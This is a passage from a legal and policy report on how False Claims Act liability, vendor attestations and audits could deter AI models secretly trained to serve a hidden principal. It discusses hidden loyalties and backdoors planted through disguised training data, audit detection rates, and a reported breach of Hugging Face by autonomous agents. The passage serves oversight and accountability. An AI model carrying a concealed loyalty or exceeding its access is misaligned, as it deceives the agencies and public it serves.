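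With this kind of access, a vendor could sign a much better test attestation, such as "A team with the weights, the March 1 checkpoint and all the training data spent 300 hours looking for hidden objectives and found none. The same team found 8 of the 10 loyalties we had planted in copies of the model." Investigators could check both statements, and the second gives the agency an estimate of how often the audit finds a hidden loyalty.

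The agency can use that estimate to decide how much a clean result should reassure it. Let *p* be the chance, before the audit, that the model is disloyal, and *d* the share of disloyal models that the audit detects. If the audit never flags a loyal model, the chance that a model is disloyal despite passing is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). Suppose the agency assumes that 1 model in 100 is disloyal. An audit that catches 80% of disloyal models lowers the chance to about 0.2%. An audit that catches 22%, the average on the hardest models in *AuditBench*, lowers it only to about 0.8%. If the audit catches none, as with the static techniques when the auditor didn't know the principal, the chance stays at 1%.

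The detection rate for loyalties planted for testing may not apply to a real one. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that the way researchers train a test model affects what auditing tools detect in it. Some training methods damage the model's general abilities, and in two sets of test models, one common tool worked better on models that kept more of them. Other methods leave obvious internal traces that make detection too easy. A vendor's score of 8 out of 10 could therefore be higher or lower than its detection rate would be for loyalties that a skilled engineer built carefully.

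The terms of an audit also matter. After autonomous OpenAI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers were limited to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigation concerned a security incident rather than a loyalty in a model, but a vendor could truthfully call an equally narrow audit an "independent investigation". An agency would need to know what the auditors could see and who chose the questions.

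### Why a vendor can't certify that a loyalty is absent

The absence attestation covers every possible principal and every situation the model might meet, but tests cover only a sample of them. Data screening can miss poisoned data designed to pass it, and weight comparisons require a clean reference model and can fail against an attacker who expects them. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that backdoors can in principle be undetectable, and Banerjee and Aarne think complete certainty about a model's integrity may never be possible.

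In the fictional case, the vice-president's statement that the model has no unauthorized modifications has a similar problem. Records could show that the company found no such modification, but they could not rule out one that the engineers disguised as routine work.

An attestation that a model is clean may be true even if nobody can support it, and for most models it probably is. A vendor whose model is clean does not violate the FCA by certifying this on poor evidence. If the model turns out to be disloyal, the attestation is false, and the remaining question about the signer is whether they acted knowingly.

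An honest mistake is a defense, but it may be hard to claim for a statement this absolute. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of common-law rules, a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker states or implies a basis for it that they know they lack. The FCA has its own definition of "knowingly", but that definition includes reckless disregard, which covers similar conduct. Suppose the vendor's security team emailed the vice-president a warning that no available test could rule out a hidden loyalty. If the vice-president signed the absence attestation anyway, they would have trouble calling it an honest mistake, even if they had never heard of the three engineers. A signer who never asked the security team might instead be accused of deliberate ignorance.

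### Knowledge qualifiers and opinions

With a phrase such as "to the best of our knowledge", an attestation becomes a claim about what people at the company know rather than about the model. If the model is disloyal and none of those people knew, the attestation is still true. Federal contractors already sign certificates of this kind when they give an agency certified cost data for a negotiated contract. They certify that the data are accurate, complete and current to the best of their knowledge and belief.

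The qualifier makes falsity harder to prove, because the plaintiff must show that someone included in "we" knew of the loyalty. But the same evidence would provide most of the proof of scienter. The attestation was false when the vice-president signed it if "we" includes the three engineers, but it may have been true if "we" means only senior management. Courts have their own rules for deciding when an employee's knowledge counts as the company's, and a vendor can avoid some of the uncertainty by naming the people whose knowledge it is describing.

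A vendor that certifies only that "we know of no hidden objective" can keep the statement true by not investigating. Deliberate ignorance satisfies the FCA's knowledge requirement, but the plaintiff must still identify a false statement, and a manager who refused to look can truthfully say that they know of nothing. Adding "after reasonable inquiry" narrows this loophole because the vendor then also certifies that it made an inquiry. If the signer asked no one, the attestation is false on that point even if the model has no hidden objective, although a court might doubt that the false statement was material or cost the government anything.

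"Reasonable" is vague, so a vendor could argue that a few emails were enough. The agency could replace it with a list of steps. The vendor might certify that it interviewed everyone who could change the training data, screened the final data mix, compared the model with a clean checkpoint and followed up on every anomaly. Each step is then a fact that the vendor's records should confirm.

A vendor might prefer to offer an opinion, such as "In our judgment, the model is free of hidden loyalties." Opinions are harder to prove false, but they can still create liability. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a case about statements to investors, the Supreme Court described three ways this can happen. The speaker may not actually hold the opinion. The speaker may attach a false fact to it, as in "we believe the model is loyal because we screened all of its training data" when the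 company screened half. Or the speaker may omit facts about the basis for the opinion, leading a reasonable reader to assume a better basis than there was. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

The same reasoning would apply to a vendor that gave an opinion of a model without having audited it, or that left out an audit in which one of two teams raised concerns. *Omnicare* interpreted securities law, so a court hearing an FCA case would not have to follow it, but the rule against half-truths in *Escobar* supports a similar conclusion.

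Federal appeals courts disagree about how far an honest opinion protects a defendant under the FCA. The main cases concern doctors who certified that patients were terminally ill and so qualified for hospice care. In *United States v. AseraCare* (2019), the Eleventh Circuit held that a reasonable disagreement between medical experts cannot by itself show that such a certification was false. The plaintiff needs further evidence, such as proof that the doctor didn't believe the certification or never looked at the patient's records. In *United States ex rel. Druding v. Care Alternatives* (2020), the Third Circuit rejected that approach and held that conflicting expert testimony can be enough to let a jury decide whether the certification was false.

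Two auditors could easily disagree about whether a pattern in a comparison of weights is worrying or a normal side effect of training. Under the Eleventh Circuit's approach, a vendor that sincerely relied on the auditor who considered it normal would have a strong argument that its opinion was not false. In the Third Circuit, the vendor might have to persuade a jury of that, or rely on its lack of scienter.

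### Choosing between a safe statement and a useful one

A vendor's lawyers would usually choose the narrowest true statement, such as "We know of no hidden objective." An honest company takes little risk in signing that, but an agency learns little from it, since a company deceived by its own engineers would sign it too. The agency would prefer an attestation that the model has no hidden objective. A careful vendor should refuse to sign that, or charge for the risk, because it knows it can't check, while a less careful vendor may sign without much thought. If the agency required this attestation, it could end up excluding the companies that best understood their own models.

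In the fictional case, the absence attestation would certainly be false, but the vice-president who signed it might not have known. The test attestation could be true if the 400 tests did not detect the loyalty. The process attestation would be false if the engineers had bypassed the log. Whether the knowledge attestation was true would depend on whether "we" included those engineers.

An agency could avoid much of this problem by asking different people to sign different statements. The company would certify its records and its audit results, including how many planted loyalties the auditors found. The agency would also ask each of the 14 people with access to training to sign this statement: "I have not trained this model to favor any person or group, and I know of nobody who has." Eleven could sign it honestly, with little trouble. The three engineers would have to either refuse, which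 would draw attention, or knowingly sign a false statement.

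## How has the Justice Department enforced cybersecurity promises?

The closest precedents for a case about an AI attestation come from cybersecurity. Since 2021 the Justice Department has used the FCA against contractors that billed the government while allegedly knowing they did not meet the security requirements in their contracts. Almost all of these contractors settled, so judges have had little chance to rule on the department's theory.

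### The Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative

On October 6, 2021, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco announced the Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative, a plan to use the FCA against contractors and grant recipients that put government information or systems at risk. According to the Justice Department's *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Announces New Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative*, the initiative targets companies that knowingly supply deficient cybersecurity products or services, misrepresent their security practices, or violate duties to monitor and report incidents. An AI vendor that discovered a secret loyalty and did not report it within GSA's 72-hour deadline would resemble the companies that fail to report incidents.

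The initiative relied on existing requirements. Since 2017, for example, defense contracts have required companies that handle certain sensitive information to follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. If a contractor knows it lacks some of those controls and sends an invoice anyway, the department may treat the invoice as a false claim.

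Officials seem to have dropped the initiative's name but continued its work. When the government joined a suit against the Georgia Institute of Technology in August 2024, the head of the Civil Division credited the initiative by name in the Justice Department's *United States Files Suit Against the Georgia Institute of Technology*. The department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026) does not mention it by name. When the defense contractor LOGZONE settled for $507,144 in June 2026, Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* (2026) linked the case to a newer body, the Task Force to Eliminate Fraud.

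### How much the department has recovered

The Justice Department reached nine cybersecurity settlements under the FCA, worth $52 million, in the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2025, according to the law blog Data Protection Report. They averaged just under $6 million each and made up less than 1% of that year's FCA settlements and judgments. The total exceeded $6.8 billion, the highest for any year, and health care accounted for more than $5.7 billion of it, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. The government has not collected the full amount, which includes the judgment against Janssen that was still on appeal, according to *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* from TAF, a group that supports whistleblowers.

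The department published these figures in January 2026, so its totals for fiscal 2026 will probably appear in early 2027. They may show a drop. Three cybersecurity settlements from fiscal 2026, with Honeywell, LOGZONE and the machining company Swiss Automation, total only about $3 million, although there may have been others. In November 2026, early in fiscal 2027, two more contractors agreed to pay a combined $18 million.

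### Five settlements compared

The table covers five of the main cases. The details on Georgia Tech come from the Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*. Those on the aerospace company ILC Dover come from Starks (2026), *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*. Those on the building-equipment company Johnson Controls come from AiSeek's *Johnson Controls agrees to pay $5 million to resolve federal cybersecurity allegations* (2026), which summarizes the department's announcement.

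| Defendant and date | Payment | What the contractor allegedly misrepresented | Breach? | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Net Federal Services, February 2025 | $11.25 million | Certified in annual reports that it met security requirements for the military health program TRICARE | None alleged | No whistleblower announced |
| Georgia Tech, September 2025 | $875,000 | Reported a security score of 98 for a computer system that did not exist | None | Two former members of its cybersecurity team |
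| Honeywell Aerospace, September 2026 | $2.04 million | Billed for work while one of its networks did not meet NIST SP 800-171 | None reported | Former employee |
| ILC Dover, November 2026 | $13 million | Billed for work while storing sensitive data in an unprotected cloud service and lacking security plans | None reported | Former director of cybersecurity |
| Johnson Controls, November 2026 | $5 million | Billed for work without the security measures its contracts required | One in 2023, with no reported link to the case | Former employee |

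The government did not need a breach to bring these cases. Brenna Jenny, the Justice Department official in charge of FCA enforcement, said in January 2026 that they are "not about data breaches" but "premised on misrepresentations", according to ComplexDiscovery's *The DOJ's Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working as Enforcement Triples*. Johnson Controls did have a breach, between February and September 2023, and notified about 578,699 people that the breach might have exposed their information. Those people brought a separate class action, which the company is settling for $5.475 million, according to *Johnson Controls $5.475M Data Breach Settlement* (Levine, 2026). The FCA allegations covered a longer period, from January 2018 to August 2025.

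An agency that bought a disloyal AI model would benefit from the same approach. If the vendor had knowingly lied about the model to get paid, the government could sue even if the model had never leaked a password, slanted a briefing, or otherwise acted on its disloyalty, although it might then struggle to show how much money it had lost.

In several of these cases, the alleged falsehood was the invoice. Georgia Tech submitted a specific score, which could be true or false. The announcement about Honeywell mentions no score or signed statement, only claims for payment that were allegedly false because the company had not met the standard. This suggests the department is willing to use something like implied certification when a contract contains a detailed list of requirements. The GSA clause contains no such list for hidden loyalties. A relator could compare Honeywell's network with NIST's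 controls one by one, but a relator relying on the GSA clause would have to argue about what "reasonable efforts" to make a model objective should have included.

Apart from a few exceptions, such as those involving Cisco and Illumina, the cases also concern the contractor's own computers rather than the product it sold. The equivalent for an AI company would be a false statement about who could access its training systems or whether it kept the required logs. Such a case might be the easiest to bring against the fictional vendor, because investigators could prove it without showing what the model had learned.

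The department has also pursued a company that made parts for defense contractors. Swiss Automation agreed to pay $421,234 over allegations that it caused others to submit false claims by poorly protecting technical drawings, according to the Justice Department's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234*.

### Employees who reported their employers

Former employees brought four of the five cases in the table. They were well placed to see the problems, and some had been responsible for fixing them. Philip Root had run cybersecurity at ILC Dover, and Christopher Craig and Kyle Koza had been senior members of Georgia Tech's compliance team. In another case, RTX, Raytheon and two Nightwing companies agreed to pay $8.4 million after Raytheon's former director of engineering sued, according to Foley's *Another FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Reinforces the Enforcement Trend* (2025).

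The relators in the table received between 17% and 23% of the settlements. Root received $2.35 million. Craig and Koza shared $201,250, more than three years after they sued, and few well-paid AI engineers would risk their careers for a payment of that size. The FCA forbids employers to retaliate against relators, but this only helps those who can win a retaliation claim.

A secret loyalty would also be harder for a colleague to notice than a missing security control. Anyone who manages a laptop can see that it lacks antivirus software, but in the fictional case a colleague would have to open a dataset labeled "tone improvements" and realize what it was for. The other possible relator is one of the three engineers. The Act lets participants in a fraud sue, but a court can reduce the share of anyone who planned and initiated it, and a person convicted of a crime for their role receives nothing.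 An engineer who helped plant the loyalty would therefore have good reason to consult a criminal lawyer before suing.

### Small payments and few admissions

Georgia Tech's contracts were worth about $31 million, so it paid less than 3% of their value. Neither the department's announcement about Honeywell nor Starks's report on ILC Dover gives a contract value, so it's hard to say whether that share is typical. ILC Dover's payment covered alleged violations between 2018 and 2024 on contracts with the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. The relator's lawyers called the payment a record in Whistleblower Law Collaborative's *ILC Dover Agrees to Pay Record High $13 Million* (2026).

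If the vendor in the fictional case settled for the same proportion as Georgia Tech, it would pay about $1.7 million on its $60 million contract, less than one monthly invoice. A relator who received 18% of that would get about $300,000. A secret loyalty is far more serious than missing antivirus software, so the government would probably demand more. But the record offers little evidence that FCA defendants usually pay close to three times the contract price.

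Most of the settlements include no admission of liability. Ingersoll Rand, which bought ILC Dover in June 2024, said it discovered the problem after the purchase and had fixed it by that October. MORSECORP, which settled in 2025, was unusual in accepting responsibility for some of the facts. Settling without an admission saves both sides the cost of a trial, but it produces no court rulings, so other contractors have only the allegations to study. This makes it hard to predict how a court would treat a new kind of attestation, such as one about an AI model.

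### The case against Georgia Tech

The Georgia Tech case came closest to producing a ruling because the university fought the government in court. Craig and Koza sued in 2022, and the government joined some of their claims and filed its own complaint in August 2024. *What to Know (and Do) About DOJ's Efforts* (Nannis, 2024) describes this as the first time the United States had led the litigation of a cybersecurity fraud case.

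The suit centered on the Astrolavos Lab, which did sensitive cyber-defense research for the military. According to the complaint, the lab had no system security plan, the document that describes how it would meet its security requirements, until at least February 2020. The plan it then adopted left out some of its laptops, desktops and servers. The lab also ran no antivirus software until December 2021. The professor who headed the lab had objected to the software, and Georgia Tech allegedly exempted the lab in violation of federal requirements and its own policies.

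The allegation about the score was more serious. Defense contractors had to report a score, out of 110, for how well their systems met NIST's controls. In December 2020 Georgia Tech reported a 98 for its whole campus. The government alleged that Georgia Tech had no campus-wide system to score, and that the 98 described a "fictitious" or "virtual" environment that would never handle the information the rules protected. Submitting a score was a condition of winning the contracts, so the government could argue that a false one had helped Georgia Tech win them.

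Georgia Tech filed a 63-page motion to dismiss in October 2024, which Crowell's *From Yellow Jackets to Red Flags* (2025) summarizes. On falsity, Georgia Tech argued that the security rules did not apply because the research did not involve the kind of information they protect. It also argued that it had never expressly certified compliance with those rules when it requested payment, and that its invoices contained no specific representations about the work. On materiality, it argued that the Defense Department had never asked about its security controls or tried to verify the score, and had kept paying after learning of the alleged violations.

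The Justice Department opposed the motion, but the parties went to mediation before the judge ruled. They reached a tentative settlement in May 2025 and completed it on September 30. Crowell, a law firm that advises contractors, thinks the low payment reflects the strength of these defenses and the modest size of the contracts. It also suggests that the government may have had trouble proving damages without a breach. These explanations are plausible, but the settlement doesn't confirm any of them.

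An AI vendor could try most of the same arguments. It could say that its invoices gave only an amount and a contract number, or that the agency never asked whether the model had a hidden loyalty. The second argument would be stronger under a contract that used only the GSA clause, which apparently doesn't require a statement on the subject. But a vendor whose model had a hidden loyalty could not easily argue that the agency kept paying after learning about it.

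Georgia Tech had a security policy and a compliance team, but allegedly set the policy aside for one influential professor. Banerjee and Aarne worry about the same weakness at AI companies whose executives can override controls on training. An attestation that describes only the written policy would miss such exceptions, so an agency should also ask for a list of every exception and who approved it.

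### Are unclear rules becoming fraud cases?

Contractors object that the department is turning disputes over complicated rules into accusations of fraud. Georgia Tech's first defense illustrates the problem. The rules covered controlled unclassified information, government information that is not secret but still needs protection. A contractor can honestly misjudge whether a research project involves such information, and the threat of triple damages may push it to settle even if it thinks it is right. Lawyers for contractors told Starks that a planned overhaul of the rules could expose more companies to FCA suits.

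The Justice Department says it pursues misrepresentations and does not punish companies for being hacked. An honest mistake about an unclear rule also falls outside the False Claims Act. Companies that cooperate can pay less. Verizon received credit for cooperating when it agreed in 2023 to pay $4.09 million over security gaps in a service it sold to federal agencies, according to Insurance Journal (2023).

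Jenny has also said that the department will ask courts to dismiss unsuitable qui tam suits more often (Morgan Lewis, *Commercial Litigation Branch Head Outlines DOJ Enforcement Priorities, Reinforces (c)(2)(a) Dismissal Authority*, 2026). Courts have given it wide latitude to have suits dismissed. In *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (Willett, 2026), decided on November 13, 2026, the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit about Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials over the relator's objection. The government had argued that the claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would impose heavy burdens.

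The contractors' objection that the rules are unclear is more convincing for some allegations than for others. People could reasonably disagree about whether the lab's research involved protected information, but it is hard to blame an unclear rule for a score given to a nonexistent system. AI vendors would have a stronger objection if the government sued over a term like "unsolicited ideological content", and a much weaker one if it sued over an attestation that lists the 14 people with access to training.

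The department's power to dismiss suits could block a case about a secret loyalty. If the person the model served had allies in the administration, the government might ask a court to dismiss the relator's suit on policy grounds. After the Fifth Circuit's ruling, the relator would probably struggle to stop the dismissal.

### The constitutional challenge to qui tam suits

The challenge that the Eleventh Circuit partly rejected in September 2026 began with Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent in a 2023 Supreme Court case about the government's power to dismiss qui tam suits. Thomas described the law behind these suits as a long-standing "constitutional twilight zone". The concern is that the suits let private people exercise power that belongs to the president. Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett agreed that the Court should consider the question in a suitable case, according to the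 law firm Seyfarth.

In 2024 Judge Kathryn Mizelle, a federal trial judge in Florida, became the first to hold the provisions unconstitutional, in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates*. She reasoned that relators exercise executive authority without being accountable to the president, according to Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Hears Oral Argument in Landmark Constitutional Challenge*. On this view, relators are improperly appointed federal officers. The Eleventh Circuit unanimously held that relators are not officers and vacated her ruling, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026).

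Mizelle's court must now consider whether the provisions also violate the Constitution's Vesting Clause, which gives executive power to the president, and its Take Care Clause, which makes the president responsible for seeing that the laws are faithfully executed. The government can take over or end a relator's suit, which may help its defense of the provisions because it leaves the executive branch with considerable control. The defendants had until October 16 to seek a rehearing and until November 30 to petition the Supreme Court, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Neither filing seems to have been reported by early December.

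Janssen has raised the same constitutional arguments in its appeal to the Third Circuit. Dinsmore reported that the trial judge declined to follow Mizelle's ruling. Because the government never joined the suit, a win for Janssen on those arguments could overturn the largest FCA judgment on record.

If the challenge succeeded in the Supreme Court, knowingly false claims would still be illegal, but the government would lose its main source of cases. Qui tam suits produced $5.3 billion of the $6.8 billion recovered in fiscal 2025. About $3.0 billion of that came from suits the government joined and $2.3 billion from suits it declined, according to Blank Rome's *DOJ Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries in FY 2025*. The government could still bring the cases it would have joined if it learned of the fraud another way, but the cases it declined would mostly disappear, because relators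 had pursued them after the government chose not to.

The department could pay for tips instead, as it has started to do in criminal cases. In October 2026 it announced the Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program, which Crowell says will pay $10,000 to $30,000 for qualifying tips at about the time prosecutors file or unseal charges. Those payments would come sooner than a qui tam reward, but Root received about 78 times the program's maximum for reporting ILC Dover. An engineer who suspected a secret loyalty would have much less reason to come forward for $30,000, and could not continue the case alone if the department chose not to pursue it.

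## What happened to companies that sold products they knew were vulnerable?

Cisco paid $8.6 million in 2019 and Illumina paid $9.8 million in 2025 to settle allegations that they knowingly sold government agencies products with security flaws. Neither admitted liability. These settlements are the closest precedents for a case about a disloyal AI model, because the flaws were in the products the agencies bought and not in the sellers' own networks. The main difference is that nobody is alleged to have planted the flaws on purpose.

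### Cisco's video surveillance software

Cisco's Video Surveillance Manager let customers run many security cameras from a central server. Its users included the Secret Service, the Department of Homeland Security, the armed forces and Los Angeles International Airport, according to Claims Journal (2019).

Parts of the software did not require a login. In a security advisory, Cisco (2013) acknowledged that a remote attacker without a password could create, change or remove camera feeds, archives, logs and user accounts. A burglar with some technical skill might have deleted both the footage of a break-in and the record of the deletion. BusinessWorld's *Cisco whistleblower gets first False Claims payout over cybersecurity* reports that the whistleblower's complaint also alleged that anyone who gained access to one camera might be able to reach a federal agency's entire network.

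The whistleblower was James Glenn, a security consultant at NetDesign, a Danish company that resold Cisco products. In 2008 he sent Cisco detailed reports through its incident reporting system, according to Constantine Cannon (2019), one of the law firms that represented him. The states that later settled with Cisco contend in NAAG's *Settlement Agreement* (2019) that the company knew of the flaws no later than May 2008. In February 2009 Cisco published a best-practices guide that it says addressed the flaws. NetDesign fired Glenn the following month, saying it needed to cut costs.

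In 2010 Glenn found that he could still break into the system, according to Security Today (2019). He spoke to an airport police detective who served on an FBI terrorism task force, and in May 2011 he filed a qui tam suit under seal in federal court in New York. Cisco published its security advisory in July 2013, more than five years after the states say it knew of the flaws. By then an outside researcher had posted several of them to a public mailing list. Cisco later wrote that sales of the older versions had ended by September 2014.

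The court unsealed the case on July 31, 2019, when the parties announced the settlement. According to Phillips & Cohen (2019), Glenn's other law firm, the federal government received $2.6 million, and up to $6 million went to 15 states, the District of Columbia and local governments. Glenn's share was 20%, or about $1.6 million. The settlement came eight years after he filed suit and about eleven years after his first warning.

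Cisco called part of the payment "a partial refund". For tax purposes, the states agreed to treat one-third of their portion, at most $2 million, as restitution. The sales at issue were well under 0.01% of Cisco's total sales, so neither the flawed product nor the payment mattered much to its finances.

Cisco defended the original design. It had acquired the software in 2007 by buying Broadware, which had used an open architecture so that customers could add their own security applications. Cisco said its 2009 guide had told users to pay special attention to building those protections, and that expectations had since risen. It also said there was no evidence that anyone had breached a customer's security.

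The states contended, without relying on a signed attestation, that claims for payment for the software were false until Cisco published the advisory. Constantine Cannon adds that the flaws caused the product to violate federal and state procurement standards. This is close to the implied certification theory that the Supreme Court accepted in *Escobar*, five years after Glenn sued. Cisco was sued even though distributors made many of the sales.

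The case also shows that agencies may keep buying a vulnerable product while a suit is under seal. The federal settlement covered purchases up to 2014, so agencies apparently kept buying the software for about three years after the Justice Department received Glenn's complaint. It is unclear whether anyone warned them before Cisco's advisory. With a disloyal model, a similar delay could mean that an agency kept using it to write intelligence briefings while lawyers investigated. The department would need to warn the agency privately so that the agency could suspend the model under the GSA clause.

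### Illumina's gene-sequencing machines

The Justice Department alleged in *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* that between February 2016 and September 2023, Illumina sold federal agencies DNA-sequencing machines with vulnerable software and without an adequate security program. The company allegedly knowingly left security out of the software's design, development, installation and later monitoring. It also allegedly gave its product security staff too little support and did not adequately correct design features that created vulnerabilities.

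Finally, the department alleged that Illumina had falsely stated that its software met cybersecurity standards, including those of NIST and the International Organization for Standardization. This made the case more conventional than the one against Cisco, because the department could compare Illumina's statements with the standards.

Erica Lenore, a former Illumina director who had managed products already on the market, brought the suit in 2023 and received $1.9 million. The case settled about two years later, much faster than Glenn's, but more than nine years after the first sales covered by the settlement. Illumina denied the allegations and said it had settled to avoid further expense and uncertainty, according to SC Media.

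The department did not allege that anyone had broken into the machines. It could allege fraud without a breach, as in the cases about contractors' own networks.

The allegations about staff and procedures could also fit an AI vendor. Suppose the vendor in the fictional case had told the agency that it followed a published standard for protecting training data, but assigned only one part-time employee to the work. If the standard required more, the vendor's statement would be false even if the model had no loyalty.

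### A defense AI company's predictions

In the Cisco and Illumina cases, the products did their main jobs but were insecure. A current dispute over Rhombus Power, a California company that sells AI software to the US military, is about whether the company's product could do its main job.

Rhombus says its software predicts events such as missile launches and invasions. Its chief executive, Anshu Roy, said the software had forecast Russia's invasion of Ukraine "months in advance almost to the day". Roy also claimed that about 25,000 of the software's roughly 32,000 predictions in 2023 were accurate, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Ready to Get Rich off Trump's Defense Department*. The company has a contract worth up to $200 million.

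In October 2026, the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) published *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling 'Predictive' AI*, an investigation of Rhombus. Citing former employees, government officials, emails and military assessments, it reported that the company often failed to deliver what it had advertised. Staff at one or more military commands believed the company was using its relationships with senior leaders to cover up product failures. Federal News Network also covered the dispute in November in *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands* (2026).

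A former Rhombus vice president also sued the company in the summer of 2026. The suit accuses Rhombus of failing to report foreign contacts and of mishandling classified information to "falsely inflate" the abilities of intelligence products it sold overseas. Rhombus told POGO that an outside law firm had investigated and found no evidence to corroborate the allegations.

No FCA claim against Rhombus appears to be public. One could exist under seal, as Glenn's did for eight years, but POGO's account contains no evidence of one. Roy's remarks in interviews would not be enough to support a claim. A plaintiff would have to connect a false statement to a request for federal money, for example by finding the statement in a proposal to a military command.

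The company's claim that its software forecast the invasion of Ukraine months ahead would be easier to check than its accuracy figure, because a dated copy of the forecast could show whether it is true. The accuracy figure means little without a definition of what counted as a prediction. If a country launches missiles on ten days a year, a system that predicts every day that there will be no launch is right 97% of the time but misses every launch.

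Users can discover that a forecasting product doesn't work, as some military staff reportedly did with Rhombus. They might not notice that a model is disloyal, because it could be the best product the agency had ever bought and serve someone else in only a few cases. Its good performance would also make people more willing to trust it in those cases.

### Known flaws and planted flaws

Glenn reported the flaw because he wanted Cisco to fix it, but the people most likely to know about a secret loyalty are the ones who planted it, and they want it to stay. A company may therefore never receive a warning like Glenn's, or may receive a much vaguer one. For example, an employee might notice that the model often praises a particular executive, which could be a sign of a secret loyalty or an accident of training. Managers who dismissed such a report would have a better excuse than managers who ignored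 detailed instructions for breaking into their product.

Andrew Harris tried without success to get Microsoft to fix critical flaws in its cloud infrastructure before the SolarWinds hack, according to whistleblower.law's *Uptick in FCA Settlements Underscores that Cybersecurity Compliance is a DOJ Priority*.

Cisco's flaw was also easy to demonstrate. An investigator could install the old software, enter a specially written web address and see whether a protected file opened. A loyalty that appears only in some conversations, like the one Lamerton and Roger trained into a model, would be harder to reproduce. A plaintiff would probably need many conversations with both the suspect model and a clean version, and experts would then argue about the difference.

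It would also help the plaintiff that somebody planted the loyalty. Cisco could say that its open architecture had a legitimate purpose and had seemed reasonable at the time, but no vendor could plausibly say that about secretly training a government model to serve one person. The vendor's better defense would be that it was a victim of its own engineers. Cisco could hardly have argued this, because it defended its product's design.

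That defense would weaken as soon as the vendor's managers learned of the loyalty. If they kept selling the model without telling the agency, they would be doing what the states accused Cisco of doing between 2008 and 2013. Under the states' theory, prompt disclosure would stop later invoices from being false on this ground. But software companies routinely publish security advisories, whereas admitting to a secret loyalty could destroy an AI company's government business, so its managers would be much more tempted to replace the model quietly and call it an upgrade.

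### Questions the settlements left open

Because Cisco settled, no court decided whether it had told customers enough in its 2009 guide. In its 2013 advisory, Cisco named specific flaws but also said that following a best-practices guide would reduce the risk, which gives its position some support. An AI vendor might warn in its model card that "large models can have unexpected biases". That would be a poor substitute for telling the agency about a particular loyalty the vendor had found, but the settlements do not establish how specific a warning must be.

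These cases also don't show how serious a flaw must be before selling the product becomes fraud. When Cisco settled, BusinessWorld reported that experts had long warned that FCA suits could punish vendors for the kinds of vulnerabilities many systems have. That concern is reasonable for ordinary bugs, since large programs always have some and a company may honestly disagree with an employee about which are urgent, but it is much weaker for a secret loyalty.

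A settlement may not end the matter for everyone. The states released Cisco from civil claims over the software but kept the right to bring criminal cases and, for the most part, to pursue individuals or bar the company from state contracts.

The states said Cisco knew about particular flaws. Much of the case against Illumina was that it knowingly ran a security program too weak to find and fix flaws. Because Illumina settled, no court decided the harder question of whether that would have been enough for liability without the alleged false statements about standards. An AI company that never checks its models for hidden loyalties would be more like Illumina than Cisco. It would have no report like Glenn's about a specific flaw, so the government would have to argue that the company knew how little it was checking.

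## Would CMMC-style affirmations and outside assessments work for AI models?

Parts of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Defense Department's program for checking contractors' security, would work for AI. A similar program could establish who had access to a model's training, whether the vendor kept proper records and what an outside auditor found. It could not yet establish that a model has no hidden loyalty, because nobody has a list of controls that would reliably prevent or reveal one. The department has also struggled to run CMMC itself. In July 2026 it suspended the phase that would have required outside assessments for many contractors, four months before the phase was due to start.

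### How CMMC works

CMMC mostly adds checks to security rules that already existed. Defense contractors used to vouch for their own security, often wrongly. In 2022 the Defense Department's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found that all ten violated the NIST standards, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS.

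*Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (eCFR, 2024), the program rule at 32 CFR part 170, sets three levels based on the information a contractor handles. The table shows how the levels were designed to work before the suspension.

| Level | Information | Security controls | Who assesses, and how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information about a federal contract | 15 basic controls | The contractor, every year |
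| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 controls from NIST SP 800-171 | The contractor or, for defense-related information, an accredited outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | Controlled unclassified information for the most critical programs | The same 110 plus 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

At Level 2, a contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each control it lacks, depending on how much damage the gap could do. A contractor with none of the controls would score −203. A contractor that scores at least 88 can receive a conditional status while it fixes its remaining gaps under a written plan, which generally can't include serious gaps. It has 180 days to finish, according to *About CMMC* from the Department of War (the Defense Department's newer name). Level 1 doesn't allow such plans.

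A senior representative called the affirming official then signs a statement that the company has implemented the requirements for its level and will maintain them. The official must sign again every year, or a Level 2 self-assessment lapses. Under *Lynn*, "has implemented" could be a false certification, but "will maintain" is only a promise. The yearly renewal makes up for much of the weakness of that promise, because a company that drops a control in March and never restores it must either disclose the problem at the next renewal or sign a false statement.

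Under the contract rule published in the Federal Register (2025), a bidder can't win a covered contract unless the government's database lists a current CMMC status for it. The acquisition regulations on *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification* count a status as current only if the contractor's compliance has not changed since the status date and an official has affirmed this. A bidder could therefore win a contract through a false affirmation, which would support a claim of fraud in the inducement.

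### MORSECORP's two scores

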